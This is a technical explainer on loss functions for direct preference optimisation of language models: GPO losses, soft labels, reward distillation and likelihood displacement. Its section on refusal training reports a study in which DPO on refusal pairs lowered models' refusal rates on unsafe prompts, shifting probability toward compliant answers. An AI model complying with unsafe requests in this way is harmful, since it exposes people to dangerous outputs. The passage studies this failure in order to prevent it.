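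## How does the choice of loss change the regularisation?

DPO and IPO apply different functions to the same margin h. Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, place them in a larger family called generalised preference optimisation (GPO), in which almost any loss from binary classification can train a policy. The choice of function affects how tightly a given β restrains the margin. It has much less effect on the best quality a policy reaches when developers tune β separately for each loss.

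### Preference learning as classification

Predicting which of two responses a rater prefers is a yes-or-no problem. A reward model solves it by subtracting one reward from the other and looking at the sign. The obvious measure of failure is the share of pairs with the wrong sign, but this measure is useless for gradient descent, because a small change in the rewards usually leaves every sign as it was. Statisticians therefore replace it with a smoother function f, which is high when the difference has the wrong sign and low when it has the right one. Tang and colleagues apply the same functions to direct methods by putting β·h in place of the reward difference:

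L_GPO(π) = E[ f(β·h) ].

The function f should be convex and slope downwards at zero, so that training begins by raising the margin. If f is also smooth and the policy can set the pair's margin freely, then when raters disagree but more than half prefer yw, the loss is still lowest at a positive margin.

The table lists the paper's six losses, with z = β·h. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the margin up, as a multiple of its push at the start of training (z = 0). One column is for a pair the policy ranks badly wrong (z = −3), and the other is for a pair it ranks clearly right (z = 3).

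| Loss | f(z) | Direct method | Push at z = −3 | Push at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 4 | −2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | New in GPO | 20.1 | 0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − z))² | New in GPO | 4 | 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | New in GPO | 0.34 | 0.02 |

GPO's squared loss sets the target margin to 1/β, while the original IPO loss sets it to 1/(2β). A β of 1 in Tang's experiments therefore corresponds to a β of 0.5 in IPO's notation.

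GPO's hinge loss is also a modified version of the original method, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which dates from 2022 and 2023. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) describes SLiC's version for human feedback as a hinge loss on log π(yw) − log π(yl), without the reference policy, plus a separate term that keeps the reference policy's typical responses likely. If the starting model already favours yw by more than the hinge's threshold, the hinge term contributes nothing for that pair. GPO measures the margin relative to the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero and the loss initially acts to increase all of them.

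The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues include it among their convex losses. It is concave below z = −log 2 ≈ −0.69 and levels off at 1, so a pair that the policy ranks very wrong has little influence. This makes the loss robust to outliers, such as pairs with a mistaken label. Under the exponential loss, the gradient at z = −3 is 20 times as large as at z = 0, where training starts, so a few mistaken labels can dominate training.

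### What happens at large margins

The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep decreasing as the margin grows, so no finite margin is optimal if all the labels for a pair agree. These losses therefore share DPO's problem with deterministic preferences. Their gradients shrink as the margin becomes large, but at different rates. If gradient descent adjusted the margin directly, the margin would eventually grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps under the logistic and exponential losses, and half as fast under the Savage loss.

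The other three losses do not drive z towards infinity. The squared loss increases again beyond z = 1, while the hinge and truncated quadratic losses are constant there. Tang and colleagues conclude that all three regularise more strongly at a given β. They repeated the IPO paper's test with three responses in a total order, using β = 1. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy converged to always choosing the best response. Under the other three, it stayed closer to the uniform reference policy.

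However, a loss that stays flat at large margins protects less against degenerate policies than one that rises again. Under the hinge loss, every margin z ≥ 1 has zero loss, even an infinite one, so the degenerate policies remain among the minimisers. Once a pair's margin reaches 1, the pair itself no longer pushes it higher, but updates for other pairs can carry it well past 1. The hinge loss does not then reduce the margin, as the squared loss would.

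The losses also differ when labels disagree. The next table shows the value of z that minimises each loss when a pair has many labels and a share p of them favours yw.

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 0.405 | 1.386 | Infinite |
| Exponential | 0.203 | 0.693 | Infinite |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

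The hinge loss ignores the size of the majority, setting the same margin for a pair that splits raters 60 to 40 as for one that splits them 99 to 1. The other losses keep this information when the data contain it. With one label per pair and no sharing between pairs, the last column applies to every pair.

### What happens near the reference policy

Early in training the margins are small, and the losses look much more alike. To show this, Tang and colleagues take a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss around z = 0:

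E[ f(β·h) ] ≈ f(0) + f'(0)·β·E[h] + ½·f''(0)·β²·E[h²].

Because f'(0) is negative, the term with E[h] rewards larger margins. The term with E[h²] penalises any margin other than zero, which is where the policy agrees with the reference about the pair. This penalty is the regularisation. Completing the square turns the right-hand side, up to a constant and a positive factor, into

E[ ( c·β·h − 1 )² ], with c = |f''(0)/f'(0)|.

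Near the reference policy, any smooth loss in the family with f''(0) > 0 therefore behaves like GPO's squared loss with β multiplied by c.

For the logistic loss, f'(0) = −1/2 and f''(0) = 1/4, so c = 1/2. For the squared loss, f'(0) = −2 and f''(0) = 2, so c = 1. At the same β, DPO therefore starts with half the regularisation of GPO's squared loss. In IPO's original notation the factor is four, so DPO at a small margin resembles IPO with β/4. The same calculation gives c = 1 for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses and c = 1/2 for the Savage loss. The table of disagreement fits these values, since at p = 0.6 every smooth loss settles close to (2p − 1)/c, which is 0.2 for c = 1 and 0.4 for c = 1/2.

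The approximation is a poor guide to what happens later. For the logistic loss, it puts the optimum at z = 2, where the slope of the true loss is still 24% of its initial value. It fails completely for the hinge loss, which is a straight line around z = 0. The expansion therefore gives c = 0, which would mean no regularisation, and it misses the kink at z = 1, where the slope becomes zero.

### A penalty on sampled responses

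The penalty E[h²] and the KL divergence are both zero when the policy equals the reference. However, the penalty averages over pairs drawn from the sampling policy μ and fixed before training, while the KL divergence averages over responses from the current policy.

This is the only difference between their gradients, apart from a constant. With u(y) = log( π(y)/πref(y) ) as before, the gradient of ½h² is

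( u(y) − u(y') )·( ∇u(y) − ∇u(y') ).

Now suppose that y and y' are independent draws from π, and average this expression over them. The cross terms vanish, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π, and what remains is

2·E[ u(y)·∇log π(y) ] = 2·∇KL(π ‖ πref).

(The derivation in the GPO paper loses the factor of 2, which does not affect the argument.) A squared penalty on the policy's own responses would therefore push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. A squared penalty on stored responses need not, and the two can disagree in either direction:

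| Change from the reference policy | KL divergence | Sampled penalty, ½h² |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected response falls from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰ and the rest barely change | 0.01 | 170 |
| A response outside the data rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 and all the others halve | 6.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the change hardly affects the KL divergence because the policy no longer produces the rejected response, but it counts in full towards the sampled penalty because the response is still in the dataset. The second row shows the problem already described for IPO, that probability can move to responses outside the data without changing the margin. No choice of f prevents this, since every loss in the family depends only on h.

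Tang and colleagues also show that reducing the sampled penalty can fail to reduce the KL divergence. Their counterexample replaces text with points on a line. The reference policy is a mixture of three Gaussians, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by a distance c. The sampling distribution μ is a mixture of three narrower Gaussians with randomly chosen centres. The KL divergence and the sampled penalty are both zero at c = 0, but the penalty also has local minima far from c = 0. Gradient descent that starts near one of these minima can settle there and never return to the reference policy.

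The example is artificial, and Tang and colleagues see reason for optimism because training starts at the reference policy, where the two measures agree best. They checked this by tracking both while training summarisation models. The KL divergence and the sampled penalty rose together when β was large, but the relationship became much looser when β was small and the policy moved further from the reference. They add that, even where the two are well correlated, the KL divergence varies by an order of magnitude more. Their figures support this only for absolute changes. The KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 30 and the sampled penalty from about 0.03 to 3, so both grew roughly a hundredfold.

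### The summarisation experiments

For the summarisation experiments mentioned earlier, Tang and colleagues trained T5 models, tiny by current standards, on Stiennon's Reddit comparisons. They give the models' size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. The 11-billion-parameter judge also relabelled all the training pairs, so that the labels and the evaluation reflected the same preferences. The opponent was a strong policy trained online with the judge's feedback. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and they checked quality every 2,000.

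All six losses reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences, but at different values of β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β near 1 and most of the others with β near 10, although one passage in the paper also puts the logistic loss's best value near 1. At large β, the policy stayed closest to the reference under the squared and truncated quadratic losses, followed by the hinge loss, and moved furthest under the other three. At small β, the losses hardly differed, as one would expect if β·h stayed close to zero throughout training, because every loss is nearly linear there.

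The Taylor expansion accounts for only part of these results, although the paper presents them as confirming its theory. The expansion predicts that the logistic loss needs twice the β of the squared loss, not the ten times found in the experiment. It also groups the exponential loss with the squared loss, since both have c = 1, but in the experiment the exponential loss behaved like the logistic loss. The shape of the loss at large margins seems to have mattered more than its curvature at zero.

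In a further experiment, Tang's team trained on the original human labels and had the language model PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries with those of the starting model. This time nearly all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, so the earlier large gap in the best β may depend on the labels or the judge. The losses again reached similar quality. When the team set β to 0.1 for every loss and compared the resulting policies directly, most results were close to even. In both experiments, choosing a suitable β mattered more than choosing a loss.

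### When the logistic loss collapses

Agarwal and colleagues at Google Research found a much bigger difference on the same summarisation task. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model for 20,000 steps with either the logistic or the squared loss, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with the starting model's. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The model trained with the logistic loss performed best after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the one trained with the squared loss kept its gains to the end. At 32 pairs per step, 2,000 steps is about one pass through Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons, so the collapse began roughly when pairs started to repeat. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.005) did not prevent the collapse.

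By the end of training, the average margin was 73 under the logistic loss and less than 5 under the squared loss. The logistic run used β = 0.1, so a margin of 73 gives z = 7.3. The curvature of the logistic loss there is about 0.0007, compared with 0.25 at zero. Where the loss is this flat, policies with very different margins have almost the same loss, so it is hard to tell from a low loss which policy training has found.

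The paper's main theorem assumes that some available policy π* minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and it bounds KL(π* ‖ π) for any policy π whose loss is close to that of π*. The bound gets worse when the loss has less curvature or when coverage is poor. Poor coverage means that errors in the policy's log-probabilities can be much larger on the responses π* would give than on the responses in the dataset. Changing the loss can improve the curvature, but improving the coverage requires different comparisons, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend choosing which responses to compare before training begins, as one would design an experiment.

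The theorem does not show that the squared loss is better overall, because π* depends on the loss. A tight bound means that training with the squared loss ends near that loss's own π*, which is useful only if that π* is a good policy. For the squared loss, the assumption about π* holds naturally when preference probabilities are linear in reward differences, a model the paper acknowledges is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

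A larger β or a smaller learning rate might have prevented the collapse under the logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues tried only β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and they report the logistic loss at 0.1, its best setting. In Tang's equally long runs, with β as high as 10 and a learning rate at most a third of theirs, the logistic loss matched the squared loss's best quality. The collapse therefore shows that the squared loss tolerates long training at settings where the logistic loss does not.

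Agarwal's team also trained both losses without the reference policy, replacing the margin with log π(yw) − log π(yl). This made the summaries slightly but consistently worse for the squared loss. For the logistic loss, it made little difference to the results against the starting model, and training collapsed with or without the reference policy.

### Tuned comparisons on newer models

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tests the effect of tuning more thoroughly, on models from 2023 and 2024. Its team trained with eight losses, trying at least six values of β for each and several learning rates for most. They used the original IPO loss. The table shows how DPO and IPO did at their best settings. GPT-4o judged the summaries against reference summaries, while the team could check the answers to the mathematics problems without a judge.

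| Task and model | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B (win rate) | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B (average accuracy) | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B (average accuracy) | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Before preference training, the two Qwen models scored 22.2% and 24.0%, so the gain from either loss was many times the difference between the two losses. Across these tasks and three more on general instructions, IPO's best β was 2 to 10 times lower than DPO's, with a geometric mean of 5.6. The Taylor expansion predicts a factor of four. The agreement is fairly good given how coarse the grid of β values was, and the predicted factor is a reasonable starting point for developers who need to find a new β when they switch from DPO to IPO.

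β made a much larger difference for two methods that originally lacked it. ORPO and ASFT score a response by its odds, π/(1 − π), instead of comparing it with a reference policy. When the team added a β to their losses and tuned it, the win rate on summaries rose by 7.0 percentage points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

After tuning, the main remaining difference was between pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and pointwise losses, which separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3.1 8B won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons when trained with the four pairwise methods, and between 13.5% and 17.3% when trained with the four pointwise methods. The gap was small or absent on the easy summarisation task and for the 3-billion-parameter model.

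The paper's explanation is that a pointwise loss also changes the overall level of the scores for a prompt, which doesn't affect their order. This uses some of the capacity the model could otherwise use to rank difficult pairs. A small artificial experiment supports this explanation, but it is still presented as a hypothesis. If it is right, the most important step is taking the difference between the two scores, which all six GPO losses do.

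These comparisons used a single pass through the preference data, so they do not contradict the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues saw in a longer run. A developer who trains briefly and can search over β has little reason to prefer either the logistic or the squared loss. For longer training, or when nobody can check the quality of responses during training, the squared loss is the more cautious choice because it reduces a margin that has grown too large. There is less evidence about the exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses, which Tang's team tested only on summaries.

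## Can softer labels prevent the overfitting?

DPO's margins diverge because a single label is recorded as 0 or 1. A developer can keep the logistic loss and replace the label with a probability such as 0.9. Each pair then has a finite target margin, and the KL penalty has an effect again. The probability can come from an assumed error rate, several raters, a judge model or a reward model. Softer labels don't stop probability from moving to responses outside the data, because the loss still depends only on the margin.

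### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed the simplest version in a 2023 note. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and trains on both orders of each pair:

L_cDPO(π) = −E[ (1−ε)·log σ(β·h) + ε·log σ(−β·h) ].

This is label smoothing, a common technique in classification. It treats one label as if it were many, of which a share 1−ε favoured yw. The gradient weight is σ(−β·h) − ε, which is zero when σ(β·h) = 1−ε, so the margin settles at

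h = log( (1−ε)/ε ) / β.

For ε = 0.1, the numerator is log 9 = 2.197. The table uses the earlier case of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, where every label favours y1.

| Assumed error rate | π(y1) at β = 0.1 | π(y1) at β = 1 | π(y1) at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | Above 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.613 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.999999 | 0.90 | 0.555 |
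| 0.4 | 0.983 | 0.60 | 0.510 |

At β = 0.1, a typical value, smoothing with ε = 0.1 still allows a margin of 22, which cuts the odds of the rejected response by a factor of about 3.5 billion. This loose limit is below the average margin of 73 in the logistic run that collapsed in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but it may still be too high to prevent such a collapse.

Smoothing the labels with ε ≈ 0.38 gives cDPO the same target margin as IPO, because the log-odds are then 0.5. When a margin overshoots the target, IPO's correction grows with the distance, while the weight on cDPO's correction never exceeds ε. Both losses set the same target for every pair with a single label.

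### Correcting for noise instead

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same assumption, that errors flip a share ε of the labels at random, but want to recover the loss that DPO would have had on the correct labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

L_rDPO(π) = −E[ (1−ε)·log σ(β·h) − ε·log σ(−β·h) ] / (1−2ε).

Apart from the scaling, only one sign has changed. Its effect is easiest to see with the identity log σ(−z) = log σ(z) − z, which turns the losses for a single pair into

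cDPO: −log σ(β·h) + ε·β·h

rDPO: −log σ(β·h) − ( ε/(1−2ε) )·β·h.

Both are the DPO loss plus a straight line. In cDPO the line penalises a large margin, and in rDPO it rewards one.

| β·h | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.197 | 0.105 | 0.325 | −0.169 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 | −0.618 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | −1.250 |

The rDPO loss has no lower bound on a pair with a single label. Its gradient weight is σ(−β·h) + ε/(1−2ε), so however large the margin, the weight never falls below 0.125 at ε = 0.1 or below 2 at ε = 0.4. The latter is twice the largest weight any pair can have under DPO.

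The correction works on average because the high loss on flipped labels offsets the low loss on correct ones. For a pair with β·h = 2.197 and ε = 0.1, the label is correct with probability 0.9, giving a loss of −0.169, and flipped with probability 0.1, giving a loss of 2.577. The average is 0.105, which equals the DPO loss on the correct label. But a dataset with one label per pair contains only one of these outcomes for each pair, so the losses have to offset each other across pairs, through shared parameters, and a model that can memorise individual pairs can avoid this.

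The two methods also move the preference probability σ(β·h) in opposite directions when a pair has many labels. The next table shows the value at which each method settles, again with ε = 0.1.

| Share of labels favouring yw | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

If 10% of labels are mistakes, rDPO is the right correction, and cDPO softens preferences that the mistakes have already softened. But rDPO also brings back DPO's overfitting problem, since the corrected preference can be deterministic. Another problem is that much of what looks like noise is genuine disagreement between raters. *ROPO* (2024) cites estimates of preference noise between 20% and 40%. If a developer mistook an 80–20 split between raters for a 20% error rate, rDPO would treat the pair as unanimous.

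Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists both methods for its widely used library, with smoothing off by default. Raising the assumed error rate restrains the policy under one method and pushes it harder under the other, so "robust to noise" is a poor basis for choosing between them.

A third way to use the same assumption is to put the errors inside the logarithm: −log[ (1−ε)·σ(β·h) + ε·σ(−β·h) ]. Christiano's team modelled rater mistakes this way in 2017. Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside as biased because its average differs from the noise-free loss. With unlimited labels, however, it has the same minimiser as rDPO. On a single label, it cannot fall below −log(1−ε), but the optimal margin is still infinite.

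### What the noise experiments show

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, rDPO's estimation error is of order √(d/n)/(1−2ε), with d parameters and n pairs. Label noise therefore multiplies the data required by 1/(1−2ε)², which is 1.6 for ε = 0.1 and 25 for ε = 0.4. The theorem assumes bounded parameters, which rules out infinite margins. It also assumes that the developer knows ε, which in practice has to be tuned.

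The first rDPO experiment used a film-review task like the DPO paper's, which rewards positive sentiment. The training set had 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps on these noisy labels, rDPO's mean reward was 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

This test favours methods that move the policy far from the reference, because the score does not depend on that distance. Positive sentiment is also a simple feature shared by all the pairs, so correct and flipped labels can cancel. If all the methods used ε = 0.4, cDPO's target was a preference probability of 0.52 on pairs where the right answer was certain. It could hardly have learned much, though a lower β might have helped.

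The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data with its original labels. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. The team chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for rDPO and used it for cDPO too, so this comparison also favours rDPO. Smoothing did help in their reward-model pipeline. On the noisy film reviews, PPO scored 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a smoothed one and 0.94 with a noise-corrected one.

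All these runs were short, so we can learn little about them from theory about the final optimum. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li instead analyse a finite number of training steps, for losses including DPO, IPO and SLiC, and describe how performance on new data declines as noise increases.

A single error rate for a whole dataset is crude, since some annotators are more careful than others. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and updates it during training. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Most public datasets don't record which annotator gave each label, which limits the method's use.

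### Soft labels from raters or a judge

Developers can estimate the preference probability of each pair instead of assuming an error rate. With several raters, the estimate p̂ is the share who chose y. Replacing 1−ε with p̂ in the cDPO loss makes the margin settle at 1/β times the log-odds of p̂. The equivalent change to IPO moves the target margin from 1/(2β) to (2p̂−1)/(2β). The estimate still has to be below 1. If five raters all choose y, p̂ = 1 and DPO's overfitting returns unless the developer also smooths the label.

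*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gets p̂ from a judge model. The judge reads both responses, and p̂ comes from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of presentation. The paper then proposes a different loss. It replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of the two, π(y)^p̂·π(y')^(1−p̂) for the preferred one and the reverse for the rejected one. This multiplies the margin by 2p̂−1:

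L_GDPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β·(2p̂−1)·h ) ].

A pair with p̂ = 0.5 has no effect on training. In cDPO, the same pair would pull the margin to zero, which according to the paper is an unnecessary update when the two answers are equally good.

But GDPO doesn't give the margin a finite target. For any p̂ above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as h grows, as if the pair had an ordinary hard label and a smaller β. The margins of the pairs with the least certain labels grow slowly at first but can end up the largest. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the margin directly with β = 0.1 and a step size of 1. After 1,000 steps, the margin is 22 for p̂ = 1 and 5 for p̂ = 0.55. After 100,000 steps, it is 69 for p̂ = 1 and 218 for p̂ = 0.55. GDPO therefore gives uncertain pairs less weight early in training, but it relies on early stopping as much as DPO does.

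The weighting seems useful in short runs. The team trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L's labels on popular datasets clustered between 0.95 and 1, so the team constructed new pairs with a less clear preference. The table shows how often the trained policies beat PaLM 2-L's responses. GIPO is the geometric version of IPO, and cIPO is IPO with the soft target.

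| Task | DPO | cDPO | GDPO | IPO | cIPO | GIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Everyday planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

Geometric averaging helped every time, but the soft labels came from PaLM 2-L rather than human raters, and the same model generated the opposing responses and evaluated the results. The gains are also small compared with the gap between DPO and IPO on the planning task.

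The paper attributes cDPO's poor results to a mismatch of objectives. On the planning data, cDPO's implicit reward predicted the judge's preferences best on average, while DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar kinds of pair to 61.6% on pairs involving GPT-4's answers. Yet the model trained with cDPO produced worse plans. The paper argues that accurate probabilities can leave the policy's most likely response in a low-reward region, and shows this in an artificial problem with 100 actions. In that problem, however, the KL-regularised optimum itself can favour a mediocre action that is very common in the data. A smaller β would correct this without making the labels less accurate.

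### Where can calibrated labels come from?

The usefulness of soft labels depends on how accurate their probabilities are. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judge models to report preference probabilities that match how often each answer is preferred. It uses strictly proper scoring rules, which work like the proper losses described earlier. One label per pair is then enough in principle, because the judge can pool evidence from similar pairs. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judges learned to predict another model's preferences.

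Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer adds only limited information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, where annotators rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. A held-out annotator agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. The strength ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but the paper warns that this doesn't make them calibrated probabilities.

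*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that when small models labelled pairs themselves, their accuracy fell to chance on subjective datasets. Fine-tuning them on some human labels first may help. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* (2026) describes earlier work that fine-tuned weak models this way and then used them to label data for stronger ones, sometimes matching or surpassing human labels.

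### Distilling a reward model

A reward model is another source of soft targets, since it too pools evidence across pairs. Fisch and colleagues train one on the comparisons and then fit the policy's implicit reward to it:

L_distill(π) = E[ ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − β·h(y1, y2) )² ].

The loss is lowest when each margin equals the reward gap divided by β. Every target margin is finite because the reward model's outputs are finite. The pairs need no labels, so a developer can generate as many as the budget allows. If the pairs cover every possible response, the minimiser is exactly the best KL-regularised policy for r, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

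The targets are also consistent with one another, because differences between scores add up. IPO and label smoothing both lack this consistency. In the earlier example with A, B and C, IPO put A ahead of C by a margin of 2/3. Without the direct comparison of A with C, the margin would have been 1, so a rater's confirmation that A is better than C reduces A's lead.

Distillation needs a reward model, so it loses what made DPO attractive. Fisch and colleagues accept this, but reply that a developer can score all the pairs once, in parallel, before training the policy. That training needs no reinforcement learning or text generation, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. But the policy inherits the reward model's errors, and the developer still has to regularise the reward model or stop its training early to keep its scores moderate.

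Fisch and colleagues also distil from a set of reward models to guard against any one being bad. For each batch, they use the reward model that best fits the policy. They add a term, KL(πref ‖ π), that penalises the policy for assigning low probability to responses the reference policy often gives.

The experiments used Reddit summaries with a planted length bias. An "oracle" reward model relabelled Stiennon's comparisons, preferring the longer summary in 61% of pairs, and later scored the results. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80%. β was tuned for each method. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from the set of five reward models usually did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model did best. Adding only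 the KL term to DPO gave no benefit over distillation.

The team had trained the five reward models on subsets with different length biases, so the policy could follow one that didn't share the bias of its own training data. Choosing such subsets requires knowing which bias to look for. A set made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

Without a planted bias, the gains nearly disappeared. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, distillation from the set of reward models beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% of comparisons and lost the same share.

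## Why can preferred responses become less likely?

Pairwise losses depend only on the margin, so they can keep falling while the preferred response loses probability, provided the rejected response loses it faster. Suppose the reference policy gives yw and yl a probability of 0.2 each and everything else 0.6:

| Policy | π(yw) | π(yl) | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
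| yw doubles | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 2.30 |
| yw halves | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.30 |

DPO, IPO and every other loss in Tang and colleagues' family rate the last two policies as equally good.

If the compared responses are sampled from πref, their log-probabilities must fall on average when training changes the policy. This is because the average of log( π(y)/πref(y) ) over these responses is −KL(πref ‖ π), which is negative for any policy π other than πref. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses alone could still rise.

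*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases of yw, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### The role of shared parameters

If each response had its own logit, every step of gradient descent would raise the logit of yw and lower that of yl by the same amount, so yw could only become more likely. Training from the reference policy in the table would reach a margin of 2.30 at the probabilities 0.49, 0.05 and 0.46.

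A language model's logits share parameters. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the first token's unembedding minus the second's, which also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

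For example, suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ in a single coordinate that runs from negative to positive meaning. Preferring "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction. This is the effect of moving it by two units:

| Token | Coordinate | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
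| Yes | 1 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have grown sevenfold, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes". (Training also changes the token vectors, which works against this effect.)

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These runs used one example with one-token answers, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.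 This is evidence against earlier papers' explanations of displacement, which included limited model capacity, interference between training examples and the initial fine-tuning.

For longer responses, their theory predicts more displacement when the two responses have similar hidden embeddings. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If Hw is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of yw and Hl is the same sum for yl, the score is

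CHES = ⟨Hw, Hl⟩ − ‖Hw‖².

The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, although they are not, so its conclusion needs an experimental check. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and at low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

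### Training a model to refuse

Displacement was most harmful in an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each prompt, they generated two responses from the model being trained and had a judge model label each one as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

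On these training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the held-out prompts were similar. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". As they did, probability shifted from refusals to answers that complied.

To prevent this, the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these paired a refusal with a compliant answer, and training on them raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the rates fell again, so filtering this way means discarding most of the comparisons.

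The experiment shows how bad displacement can get, but not how often it is harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that direct methods have improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. A prompt for advice has many good answers near yw, so probability that leaves yw can move to one of them, whereas when yw is a refusal, the main alternative is complying.

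### Where does the probability go?

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a single training step on one example changes the model's predictions on another. To first order, the change in the log-probabilities for a prompt xo after a step of size η on a prompt xu is

Δlog π(·|xo) ≈ −η·A(xo)·K(xo, xu)·G(xu).

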